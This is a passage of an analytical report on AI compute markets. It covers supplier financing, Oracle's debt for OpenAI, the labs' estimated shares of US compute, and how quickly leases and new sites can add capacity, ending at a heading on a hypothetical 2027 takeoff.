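This reply is much stronger for the past than for the future. To meet its commitments, Anthropic will need either rapid growth or credit from suppliers. Some of its revenue may also be less reliable than it looks. Asianet Newsable asked how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from distillation, in which other developers use Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, and the amended filing gave no further detail on how much revenue it brings in.

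The reply also works less well for OpenAI, which loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue and so depends more on investors, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

Circular financing can affect which labs get chips even if it never causes a crash. A lab backed by a rich supplier can outbid one that isn't, regardless of what customers think of them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, pointed out that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic defaulted, much of its pooled compute could go to a competitor, since Google is the most obvious buyer for second-hand TPUs.

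### Oracle's borrowing for OpenAI

Oracle is the clearest test of how much a supplier can borrow to serve a lab. It is borrowing heavily to build 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI, whose contract makes up about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), by a long-standing critic of Oracle's finances, argues that "OpenAI is essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating." Lenders who might hesitate to lend to OpenAI lend to Oracle instead, but in July S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above "junk", the grade for risky debt.

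Borrowing became more expensive as lenders grew nervous. Oracle sold bonds due in 2029 at a yield of 4.6% in February, and in November its debt due that year yielded 7%, according to Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle*. Higher interest rates on US government debt explain part of the increase, but Oracle's premium over those rates also grew from 0.95 to 2.40 percentage points. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default cost about $305,000 a year, up from $58,000 a year earlier. Investors valued an $18 billion loan for an OpenAI site in New Mexico at about 90 cents on the dollar. The site was waiting for a permit, and some finished buildings had no power.

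These rates reduce Oracle's profit but don't make the project impossible. At $50 billion per gigawatt, an extra 2.4 percentage points of interest would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 9% of the $13 billion or so that OpenAI seems to pay for a gigawatt-year. The bigger constraint may be how much Oracle can raise. On October 28 it promised to sell no more than $20 billion of new shares and bonds through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing, and on November 2 it used the whole amount.

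On November 20 Oracle posted on X that it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary were wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle said its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete, and it expected the first Vera Rubin racks at its next gigawatt-scale site within weeks. It forecast positive free cash flow, the cash left after investment, from the second half of fiscal 2028.

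According to *Oracle Aktie*, another AktienCheck article, Oracle's shares rose 14% on the next trading day and the Nasdaq 100 rose 7%, so only part of Oracle's gain can have come from the statement. Oracle didn't explain how the funding was divided, but it said the funding included vendor financing, which means some of its own suppliers are helping to pay for the build.

Even if Oracle is right, the statement covers only the current contract. Oracle expects to pay for further growth from its own cash flow starting in fiscal 2029. If OpenAI wanted several more gigawatts from Oracle before then, it would probably have to pay in advance or bring its own chips.

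Neoclouds are in a weaker position. If Oracle pays 7% or more with an investment-grade rating, companies with lower ratings presumably pay more. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, saw little near-term risk for OpenAI's large cloud suppliers but thought companies focused on renting out compute could suffer if the shortage eased, because they rely on expensive financing (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026). Some companies could still borrow, however. Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centers.

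### Can OpenAI pay?

Published figures for OpenAI's revenue differ. In late September the press put its annualized revenue, a yearly projection from recent sales, at about $70 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a strongly bearish article, the Financial Times reported roughly $50 billion on October 8 and attributed the difference to the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners. The higher figure presumably counted the full price customers paid for OpenAI's models through companies such as Microsoft, including the part those companies kept.

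The lower figure is more credible, because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also put revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September. It is also the better guide to what OpenAI can pay in rent, since OpenAI can't spend money that a partner keeps.

In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter. The newspaper's sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that it was still at a very early stage of earning money from AI and that its advertising business was growing quickly.

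OpenAI has agreed to buy around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, while OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027. Actual payments should start below that average, and some of the contracts only set a maximum. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can probably cover a large gap for a year or two. After that it would need much higher sales, new investors or easier terms from its suppliers. Investors had already cut the target valuation in its latest funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

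The day after the Journal's report, the shares of OpenAI's suppliers fell by very different amounts.

| Supplier | OpenAI's contracts as a share of backlog, at most | Fall in share price, December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 45% | 9.4% |
| Microsoft | 37% | 3.7% |
| Amazon | 24% | 1.7% |
| CoreWeave | 17% | 12.2% |
| Cerebras | – | 17.7% |

CoreWeave depends on OpenAI much less than Microsoft does, yet its shares fell more than three times as far. CoreWeave carries a lot of debt, while Microsoft has a large, profitable business that could absorb the loss. Cerebras is small, and its OpenAI contract is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue. Investors seem to have worried more about whether a supplier could survive without OpenAI's payments than about how much it had sold to OpenAI.

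### Revenue, capital and research lead

Chips go to the labs with the highest expected revenue and the best access to capital. Chip owners and lenders don't directly reward good research, but research and revenue are closely related because better models attract customers quickly. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6, according to Freedom Bunker's description of a Journal chart. After GPT-6.2, it fell back to the mid-30s. The chart covers only part of the market because its data came from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models.

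Customers can switch labs in weeks, but large compute contracts last five to ten years. If OpenAI keeps paying, it will receive Oracle's capacity from 2027 whether or not its models are the best by then. A lab that overtakes OpenAI can rent only capacity that others have not already reserved. The distribution of chips therefore reflects what investors and owners expected a year or more earlier.

Investment can sometimes make up for weak sales. In early 2025 Anthropic's revenue covered well under half of its compute costs, and it could keep buying compute only because Amazon, Google and other investors expected it to grow. Their bet has worked so far. Investors can also fund the wrong lab, as they did with SpaceX, which later rented its idle chips to Anthropic.

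This process works worst when a lab's lead doesn't produce sales. A lab that concentrated on research, or held back its strongest model because it considered the model unsafe to release, would earn less than a competitor that sold a weaker one. It would then lose chips to that competitor unless investors made up the difference. To persuade them, it would have to show them what it had built.

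## How much of the country's compute leases bring to one lab

At the end of 2025, OpenAI directed about 13% of the AI compute that American companies owned, Google DeepMind about 12% and Anthropic about 9%. These are middle estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of about two. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute, while DeepMind used less than half of Google's compute.

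### The national stock

Nobody publishes a total for installed US compute. Epoch AI doesn't record where chips are, so the best available method is to take the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 and subtract what foreign companies own. Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so American companies owned at most 95%. The five American hyperscalers owned 71%. SpaceX's data centers in Memphis add almost 3 points, and CoreWeave and other American neoclouds add a small amount, so American companies owned at least about 75%.

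Low: 12 million × 75% = 9.0 million

Middle: 16 million × 85% = 13.6 million

High: 16 million × 95% = 15.2 million

The middle case uses Epoch's assumption that chips take one quarter to install, and the midpoint between the two ownership limits.

### What each lab directs

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because it is based on the company's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the resulting estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents against a second estimate of 1.64 million, calculated from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and rental prices at the time.

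The power estimate for Anthropic comes from a competitor. In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, according to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch assumed that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of that power and calculated:

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million

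Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic is, if anything, too high, even though OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That is 45% of OpenAI's cloud bill, while 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's power. Both ratios could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or if Trainium chips were much cheaper to rent. Still, Anthropic's total can't be very low. Amazon's Rainier campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, probably all for Anthropic, and an Amazon site in Mississippi may have added 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs.

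For Google, the hard part is working out how much of the fleet goes to DeepMind:

4.98 million owned × 69% installed × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The estimate that DeepMind's models and research used 46% of Google's machine-learning compute is partly guesswork. Google has disclosed that its cloud business gets around half of that compute, but the cloud business also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for companies. Epoch assumed that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half.

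| Lab | Compute it directed, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 7% | 12% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 6% | 9% | 19% |

The low share divides the lab's lowest chip count by the highest national stock, and the high share divides its highest count by the lowest stock. Either extreme requires both estimates to be wrong in opposite directions, so the true shares are probably closer to the middle. DeepMind's 28% is especially unlikely. It could have had 2.55 million chips only if Google installed chips quickly, which would have made the national stock larger too. With 12 million chips running in the US instead of 9 million, DeepMind's share would be 21%.

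### Signed gigawatts and running gigawatts

Anthropic reportedly signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts of compute in eleven months. At the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, that would be about 12.8 million H100-equivalents, or 94% of all the compute American companies had running at the end of 2025. Anthropic's actual share was far smaller, since most of the contracted capacity will arrive from 2027 onward. By then, the national stock will be several times larger.

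The 14.8 gigawatts is about four times the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026, which was a little more than 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom is also for about 3.5 gigawatts, but Quartz (2026) reported that this capacity would only start arriving in 2027. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) projected from Anthropic's deals that it would have over 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Broadcom alone expects Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

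OpenAI's totals also mix running, identified and planned capacity. According to the April memo, OpenAI had identified more than 8 gigawatts and planned to have 30 by 2030. It had 1.9 gigawatts running four months before the memo. A source told taekim that the company could see where another 14 would come from.

Dollar totals are an even worse guide to how many chips a lab has this year. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Its compute bill rose by only two-thirds, from about $3.35 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second. The bill is a better guide to how many chips Anthropic had, although higher prices also pushed it up.

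No published estimate for the end of 2026 covers every lab, but the available figures allow a rough one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, gives 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity over a year. The world's stock tripled in 2025. Growth of 2.6 to 3 times would bring the American stock to between 35 and 41 million H100-equivalents.

If Anthropic reaches 3.5 gigawatts by the end of the year, it will have added about 2.1 gigawatts. At 900 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a range that covers a mix of older and newer chips, the full 3.5 gigawatts would come to 3.1 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8 to 10% of the American stock. Its share would barely have changed in a year of record deals, because everyone else was building too. Anthropic's spending is roughly consistent with this. It paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter,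 which would rent 2.5 to 3.1 gigawatts at $13 to 16 million per megawatt-year.

OpenAI's share probably rose. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. Anthropic later gave a much lower figure for itself, so the forecast for OpenAI might also be too high. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That would rent an average of 3.1 to 3.8 gigawatts over the year, which roughly fits an increase from 1.9 gigawatts to 5 or 6. If the added capacity is mostly Nvidia's newer chips, OpenAI would end the year with 5.5 to 6.7 million H100-equivalents, or 13 to 19% of the American stock.

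### Where the count can go wrong

Counting a rented chip for both its owner and its tenant can inflate a total. By mid-2026, SpaceX's data centers in Memphis held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, including about 280,000 in the first building, which Anthropic rents. Crediting SpaceX with the whole fleet and Anthropic with its lease would give 1.68 million, 20% more than exists. Epoch AI avoids this by subtracting what a parent company rents out before it estimates a lab's compute. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) instead leaves tenants out when it has already counted the operator. Either method works on its own, but figures from the two can't be added together.

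Epoch leaves the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which pays for them. Anthropic's equivalent chips make up roughly 10% of its compute, and it may not be able to move them to research. Excluding them would lower Anthropic's share from 9% to about 8%.

American companies own chips abroad, and foreign companies own chips in the United States. Park's article on Anthropic's sites lists 133 megawatts in Norway, almost 4% of the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026. In the other direction, the British company Nscale owns a campus in West Virginia.

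Dividing a lab's worldwide chip count by only the chips on American soil can overstate its share of the country's compute. Suppose a fifth of American-owned compute is abroad. Dividing OpenAI's worldwide total by the remaining 10.9 million would give it a share of 16%. If a fifth of OpenAI's compute were abroad too, its correct share would still be 13%. Public data don't show how much of each lab's compute is abroad, so the estimates here go by who owns the chips.

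A megawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips does about 75% more computing than a megawatt of its older H100s, under Epoch's assumptions about server power use.

| Chips | H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 750 |
| Google's TPUs, fleet average | about 1,010 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 1,210 |

This is why Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 but only 68% of its computing capacity. Sources can also differ on one lab's power, as 22V Research gives Anthropic 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, while OpenAI's memo gave it 1.4. Both figures could describe the same machines if the larger one includes cooling and other overheads, which can add 10% to 70% to the power the computing equipment uses. Epoch gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes these overheads, in which case OpenAI had fewer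 chips than the table suggests.

Even H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit, because a chip that runs AI agents also needs fast memory and fast connections to other chips. Epoch found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its computing capacity. A lab with newer chips therefore has a larger share of useful capacity than its share of H100-equivalents, at least for inference.

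### Who else uses the chips

More than half of American compute was outside the five leading labs at the end of 2025. The table divides the middle estimate of 13.6 million among its users. The figures for Google's and Meta's other work come from Epoch's models of their fleets.

| User | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 12% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 9% |
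| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 7% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 5% |
| Google's other internal work | 0.74 | 5% |
| Meta's advertising and recommendations | 0.83 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 5.88 | 43% |

Google has the largest reserve of compute that it could move to its own lab. If it gave its other internal compute to DeepMind, the lab's share would rise from 12% to 17%. If it also stopped renting chips to outside customers, the share would reach about 25%, more than OpenAI and Anthropic had combined. But Google earns a lot of money from its search and advertising systems and from its cloud customers, who include Anthropic.

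Meta owns many chips but now also rents a lot of compute. In 2025 it signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius (a neocloud) that total $7 to 8 billion a year by Epoch's count, enough to rent roughly half a gigawatt. Little of this capacity was running at the end of the year. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose advertisements and posts. These systems raise its revenue today, so its AI lab has to compete for chips inside the company as well as outside it.

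Microsoft's leases are harder to assign to one lab. It has reportedly committed about $80 billion to neoclouds, enough to rent 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts for five years at the prices labs seem to pay. Some of these chips may end up serving OpenAI, so the $80 billion can't all be counted as compute for OpenAI's rivals. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, when another, almost certainly OpenAI, reached 20%. OpenAI might have gained new chips, or it might have started paying CoreWeave directly for chips it had previously used through Microsoft.

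The remaining 43% includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI products, smaller labs, and companies that run freely downloadable models. It also includes ordinary cloud customers, who use AI chips for work such as drug research, robotics and video. The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers might account for as much as 3 of the 43 percentage points. The 43% is calculated by subtracting the other rows from the total, so any error in those rows affects it. If the national stock were only 9 million, the remainder would be about 14%, so it is very uncertain how much compute is outside the leading companies.

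### Pooling into a group of labs

The same five leading labs had about 32% of American compute at the end of 2024 and 45% a year later. The 2024 share is based on Epoch's estimates for that date and a national stock one-third as large.

No lab pulled away from the others, however. OpenAI had 26% of the five labs' combined compute at the end of 2024 and 28% a year later. A standard measure of how evenly something is split is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the shares. It would be 5 if the five labs had equal shares and 1 if one lab had everything. It was about 4.6 in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025.

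Leases help explain both trends. OpenAI uses them to combine chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, none of which runs one of the five leading labs. But leases also divide Google's chips, since Google rents some of them to Anthropic instead of giving them to DeepMind.

### What leases add and what a merger would add

Leases account for nearly all of OpenAI's 13% share of the country's compute and Anthropic's 9%. Those figures overstate how much renting added, since each lab could have spent its rent on chips instead. OpenAI's cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 came to about $23 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would have built less than half a gigawatt and given OpenAI a share of about 3%. On this comparison, renting added roughly 10 percentage points. OpenAI could have narrowed the gap by borrowing, but as a young company losing money, it would have had trouble borrowing enough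 to close it.

A national project that merged the five labs would have directed 45% of American compute at the end of 2025, 3.5 times OpenAI's share. Taking over Google's and Meta's other internal chips would have raised its share to 57%. To get the rest, the government would have had to take chips from thousands of cloud customers.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would take about eleven months to gain as much compute as the merger would give it at once. The merger would be worth more than eleven months of growth, though, because the combined project would also keep growing and would stay several times larger than any single lab would have been. It would lose most of its advantage over a private lab only if one lab came to dominate the others.

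The project would also inherit the labs' customers. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have used about 800,000 if it divided its compute the same way as in early 2026, and Epoch's evidence weakly suggests that DeepMind used about a million. Merging only the three labs' research and training compute would have given the project about three times as much as OpenAI used for those purposes, without shutting down any products.

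Leases could also bring the leaders to that scale, though perhaps not quickly. In May Epoch gave an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If they divided it evenly, each would have 40%, close to the share of American compute that the five labs hold together today. That lead in growth would be hard to sustain, however, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have managed it in 2026. The two labs would also depend more on new chips as they used up the rest of the market. Epoch calculated that continuing to quadruple their compute would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year.

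## How fast contracts can move capacity

A lab trying to keep quadrupling its compute every year during a takeoff would have to account for lead time, the time between signing a contract for capacity and being able to use it. Lead time depends mainly on where the chips come from.

| Way of getting more research compute | Case | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Move the lab's own chips from customers to research | Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | Days, probably |
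| Rent machines that are already running | Anthropic at Colossus, May and June 2026 | Weeks |
| Take over chips when another tenant leaves | Google's chips at SpaceX, from the end of 2026 | 90 days or more |
| Wait for new tranches | OpenAI and TensorWave, November 2026 | About a year |
| Build new sites | OpenAI's campus in Milam County, Texas, since January 2025 | Years |

### Taking chips from customers

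A lab that stops serving some of its customers can use the freed machines for research almost at once, because it already pays for them and its software already runs on them. No lab has published how long a large switch takes, but a few days is a reasonable guess.

Anthropic's accounts limit how much it could gain this way. Paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%, according to Tom's Hardware. Free users made up the rest. If Anthropic ended all paid service, its research compute would therefore grow by at most:

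27% ÷ 66% ≈ 41%

Cutting off free users as well would raise the gain to about 52%. Either gain would come only once, while a lab whose compute grows as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025 adds 41% every three months.

The switch would also be very expensive. At the same split, the chips serving paying customers in the third quarter cost Anthropic at most $2.7 billion. They brought in $17.0 billion of revenue, or nearly $14 billion after partner fees and marketing, if those took the same share as in the first half. Anthropic could rent that much extra compute at twice the normal price for a little over $5 billion, so it would make sense to rent all available compute before turning customers away. A lab could also turn customers away in steps, starting with free users and the cheapest subscriptions.

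OpenAI would gain more. It split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, so ending all its services would roughly double its research compute. The labs with the most customers would benefit most from this option, although they would also lose the most revenue.

### Renting machines that already run

SpaceX ramped up Anthropic's capacity at Colossus during May and June 2026, according to the prospectus passage in Willison (2026). By the end of June, eight weeks after the companies announced the lease, Anthropic probably had most of its 325,000 GPUs. No other lab is known to have rented that much compute as quickly.

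The speed of the Colossus 1 deal depended on SpaceX having machines that it had struggled to use. Growth slowed once those were gone. Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX was about 440 megawatts in June and was planned to reach 1.1 gigawatts in December, but SpaceX had to install many of the chips first. Another deal that fast would need another owner with a large idle cluster, or one willing to interrupt its own work.

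### Taking over capacity from another tenant

When no chips are idle, a lab may have to wait for another customer to give some up. Either SpaceX or Google can end their contract on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so another lab could get the chips Google rents around the end of March 2027 at the earliest. Few large contracts allow this. Most of Anthropic's long-term contracts let it leave only if the supplier fails, and rivals can't expect those chips to become available before the 2030s.

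But older contracts do expire. Oracle (2023) announced that Microsoft would rent chips from it to run the AI models behind Bing's conversational search. Microsoft later declined to renew the contract and had been turning off the rented machines for some months by November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*, which cited a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The machines used an older generation of Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's needs.

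Public reports don't name the next tenant, but Oracle probably won't have trouble finding one. It told Reuters that demand for earlier-generation GPUs remained strong. According to ServerNews, Oracle said customers renewing contracts for four-year-old chips had paid 20% more than they did originally. Oracle had a reason to advertise this, given investors' doubts about its finances, but the claim fits the rise in market rents for even the oldest chips.

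The most likely takers are companies that need inference and don't mind older hardware. A frontier lab could also use such chips to serve customers, which would free newer ones for training. Microsoft gave up the Oracle machines although it was short of compute. In June a source had described it as "shopping for capacity everywhere", according to Techzine. This suggests that an old cluster can be a poor fit for one tenant even when others will pay more for it every year.

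Companies have also taken over sites that a competitor gave up before any chips arrived:

- In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), Meta then considered leasing the expansion site, and Nvidia helped to arrange the talks.
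- In April Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Vera Rubin chips at a campus in Narvik, Norway, that Nscale had first discussed with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).
- In August Anthropic signed for the Nscale campus in West Virginia that Microsoft had left that summer.
- In November a lease between TensorWave, a neocloud, and the developer Fermi lapsed because they had missed the deadline to complete it. Fermi then announced a preliminary agreement with an unnamed hyperscaler for 600 megawatts at the same Texas campus, ServerNews reported. The hyperscaler promised to pay $200 million in advance, partly to bring power to the site.

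Each time a company abandoned capacity, the next in line was a frontier lab or a hyperscaler. A lab that wanted such capacity during a takeoff would therefore have to bid quickly against companies of its own size. Taking over a site would save the months spent on planning, but the lab would still have to wait for the building and the chips.

### Tranches that take a year

On November 16, 2026, TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips for six years. It expects to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). On that schedule, OpenAI will wait two to seven months for the first chips and a little over a year for all of them.

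TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed when it signed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). It has to reach about 13 times that capacity in some 15 months. It says it has secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data-center capacity, but it hasn't named the sites for OpenAI. It had also just lost the Fermi lease for up to 650 megawatts.

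Money could be a problem too. Neither company gave a price, but 22V Research found that Nscale and Lambda were renting out Vera Rubin capacity for about $16 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, OpenAI's contract would be worth about $44 billion. AMD's chips may be cheaper, but TensorWave, which raised $350 million in June, would still have to borrow many times that to buy them.

Anthropic's Azure contract took about as long. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported that in November 2025 the company agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft and to contract for up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Its minimum purchase period began in November 2026. Some chips may have arrived earlier, because a minimum purchase period doesn't always start with the first delivery.

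These cases fit Anthropic's practice of buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Most of the chips it used in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion, came from decisions made between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion.

If a takeoff began in January 2027, a lab with the same habits would spend the first six months receiving chips it had ordered between mid-2025 and mid-2026. It would have decided how many to order without knowing that a takeoff was coming.

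### Sites that take years

OpenAI began looking for its own sites in January 2025. Its staff searched the country for places that could each support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, and preferred those where power would arrive in 2026 and 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. One was a 1-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas. On January 9, 2026, OpenAI chose SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, to build and operate it. The search, financing and talks with SoftBank had taken almost a year.

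OpenAI's difficulty was partly its weak credit. Lenders offered much better terms when a safer company such as Oracle signed the lease, so OpenAI gave up ownership but kept control of the design. At Milam County, it can decide how the chips connect, how the site cools them and how much power each rack gets.

Some companies promise to build faster. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-center project with Fluidstack in November 2025 and expected sites in Texas and New York to open during 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. Fluidstack probably had land and power connections ready. By contrast, Nscale's site in Loughton may have no grid power until the 2030s.

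A lab can get new capacity sooner by buying the parts with long delivery times early, and these are cheap compared with the chips. In late September 2026, Anthropic secured 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for about $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report that CNA relayed and Reuters could not verify. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, a full data center of that size would cost about $85 billion, so the generators are about 4% of the total.

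22V Research estimates that a powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, rents for about $2 million per megawatt per year, an eighth of the price of a full Vera Rubin rental. A lab could hold a gigawatt of shells in reserve for $2 billion a year and need only the chips when a takeoff began. The wait would then depend on how quickly chip makers could deliver, and their other customers would be asking for the same chips.

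### Porting software, wiring chips and guarding models

A lab can't immediately use every chip that comes free. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium need different compilers and low-level routines, and they are networked differently. To move a model from one to another, engineers have to rewrite the routines that do most of the arithmetic, tune them for the new chip's memory, and check that the results still match. This could take months for a lab that has never used TPUs, and training is harder to move than inference.

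Anthropic has already done much of this work for the four chip families it uses. In a rush for capacity, it could bid for nearly any large cluster in the country, while a lab that used only Nvidia chips would have to skip clusters built on other chips.

Network layout matters most for large training runs. AMD's Helios rack joins 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one machine, with 260 terabytes per second of bandwidth between them, according to ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026). TensorWave's sites will link these racks with Ethernet, which is slower, so a lab renting one would have to plan its training run around groups of 72 GPUs.

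Changing a network after the owner has designed it takes weeks or months. In November 2026 the neocloud IREN delayed some deliveries because Microsoft had asked for changes to the network design, The Indian Express reported. Delivery of capacity worth more than $4 billion in annual revenue slipped from the end of December to January, and perhaps to late February. A lab that took over somebody else's cluster at short notice might accept the existing network layout instead.

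A cluster's size is harder to change than its wiring. In 2023 Oracle's largest clusters held 32,768 A100s or 16,384 H100s, according to ITWeb's *Microsoft taps into Oracle's computing power for Bing conversational search*. Leasing ten separate 16,000-chip clusters doesn't provide a single 160,000-chip cluster for training. But most research doesn't need one, since final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Scattered clusters would suit the many smaller experiments quite well, and would also suit a lab running thousands of AI agents as researchers.

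Moving data rarely takes long. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second could move in under three minutes. The same link would need about nine days to move a 10-petabyte library of text, images and video. A lab could begin inference within hours but might have to wait a week or two to start training on the full data. A direct link between Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds let Microsoft manage Oracle's machines with its own Azure software.

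Security can rule out a supplier. To answer customers' requests, a lab has to put its model on the rented machines, where a dishonest employee or an intruder could try to copy it. Microsoft rented Oracle's machines only for inference, so Oracle got no insight into the training data, according to inside-it.ch's *Wegen Bing-KI* (2023). OpenAI will have its TensorWave sites to itself, which removes the risk from other tenants but not from the operator's staff.

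Formal rules can also stop a deal. Business Insider reported that talks about moving some of Microsoft's work to Oracle's cloud, a deal worth about $3 billion, collapsed in June 2026 because Oracle's public cloud lacked FedRAMP certification, the US government's security standard for cloud services. According to Techzine, an Oracle executive said adding it would be a massive engineering job. Oracle said the details were inaccurate, Windows Central reported.

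### What speed costs

Anthropic paid a premium to get compute quickly in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5.0 billion of its $9.86 billion compute bill on short-term compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At about $34 million per megawatt-year, the rate implied by the June terms with SpaceX, $5.0 billion a quarter would rent about 590 megawatts. The other $4.86 billion would rent 1.2 gigawatts at the $16 million per megawatt-year that 22V Research gives for long contracts. At these rates, Anthropic spent half of its compute budget on roughly a third of its capacity.

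Renting those 590 megawatts at the long-term price would have cost about $2.4 billion. The premium for speed was around $2.6 billion in one quarter, far more than Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. Both prices are estimates, and Trainium and TPU capacity may cost less than $16 million, which would make the premium larger.

Anthropic plans to "backfill" its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased data centers open. But in its November filing, it expected its use of short-term compute "to continue to increase in the near term", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

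Other tenants also find fast suppliers expensive. ServerNews reported that Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year. But senior Microsoft executives have complained about the neoclouds' high costs and delays, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026), a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft has tightened its oversight of projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale and withdrawn from some that it considered risky.

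### A takeoff that begins in January 2027

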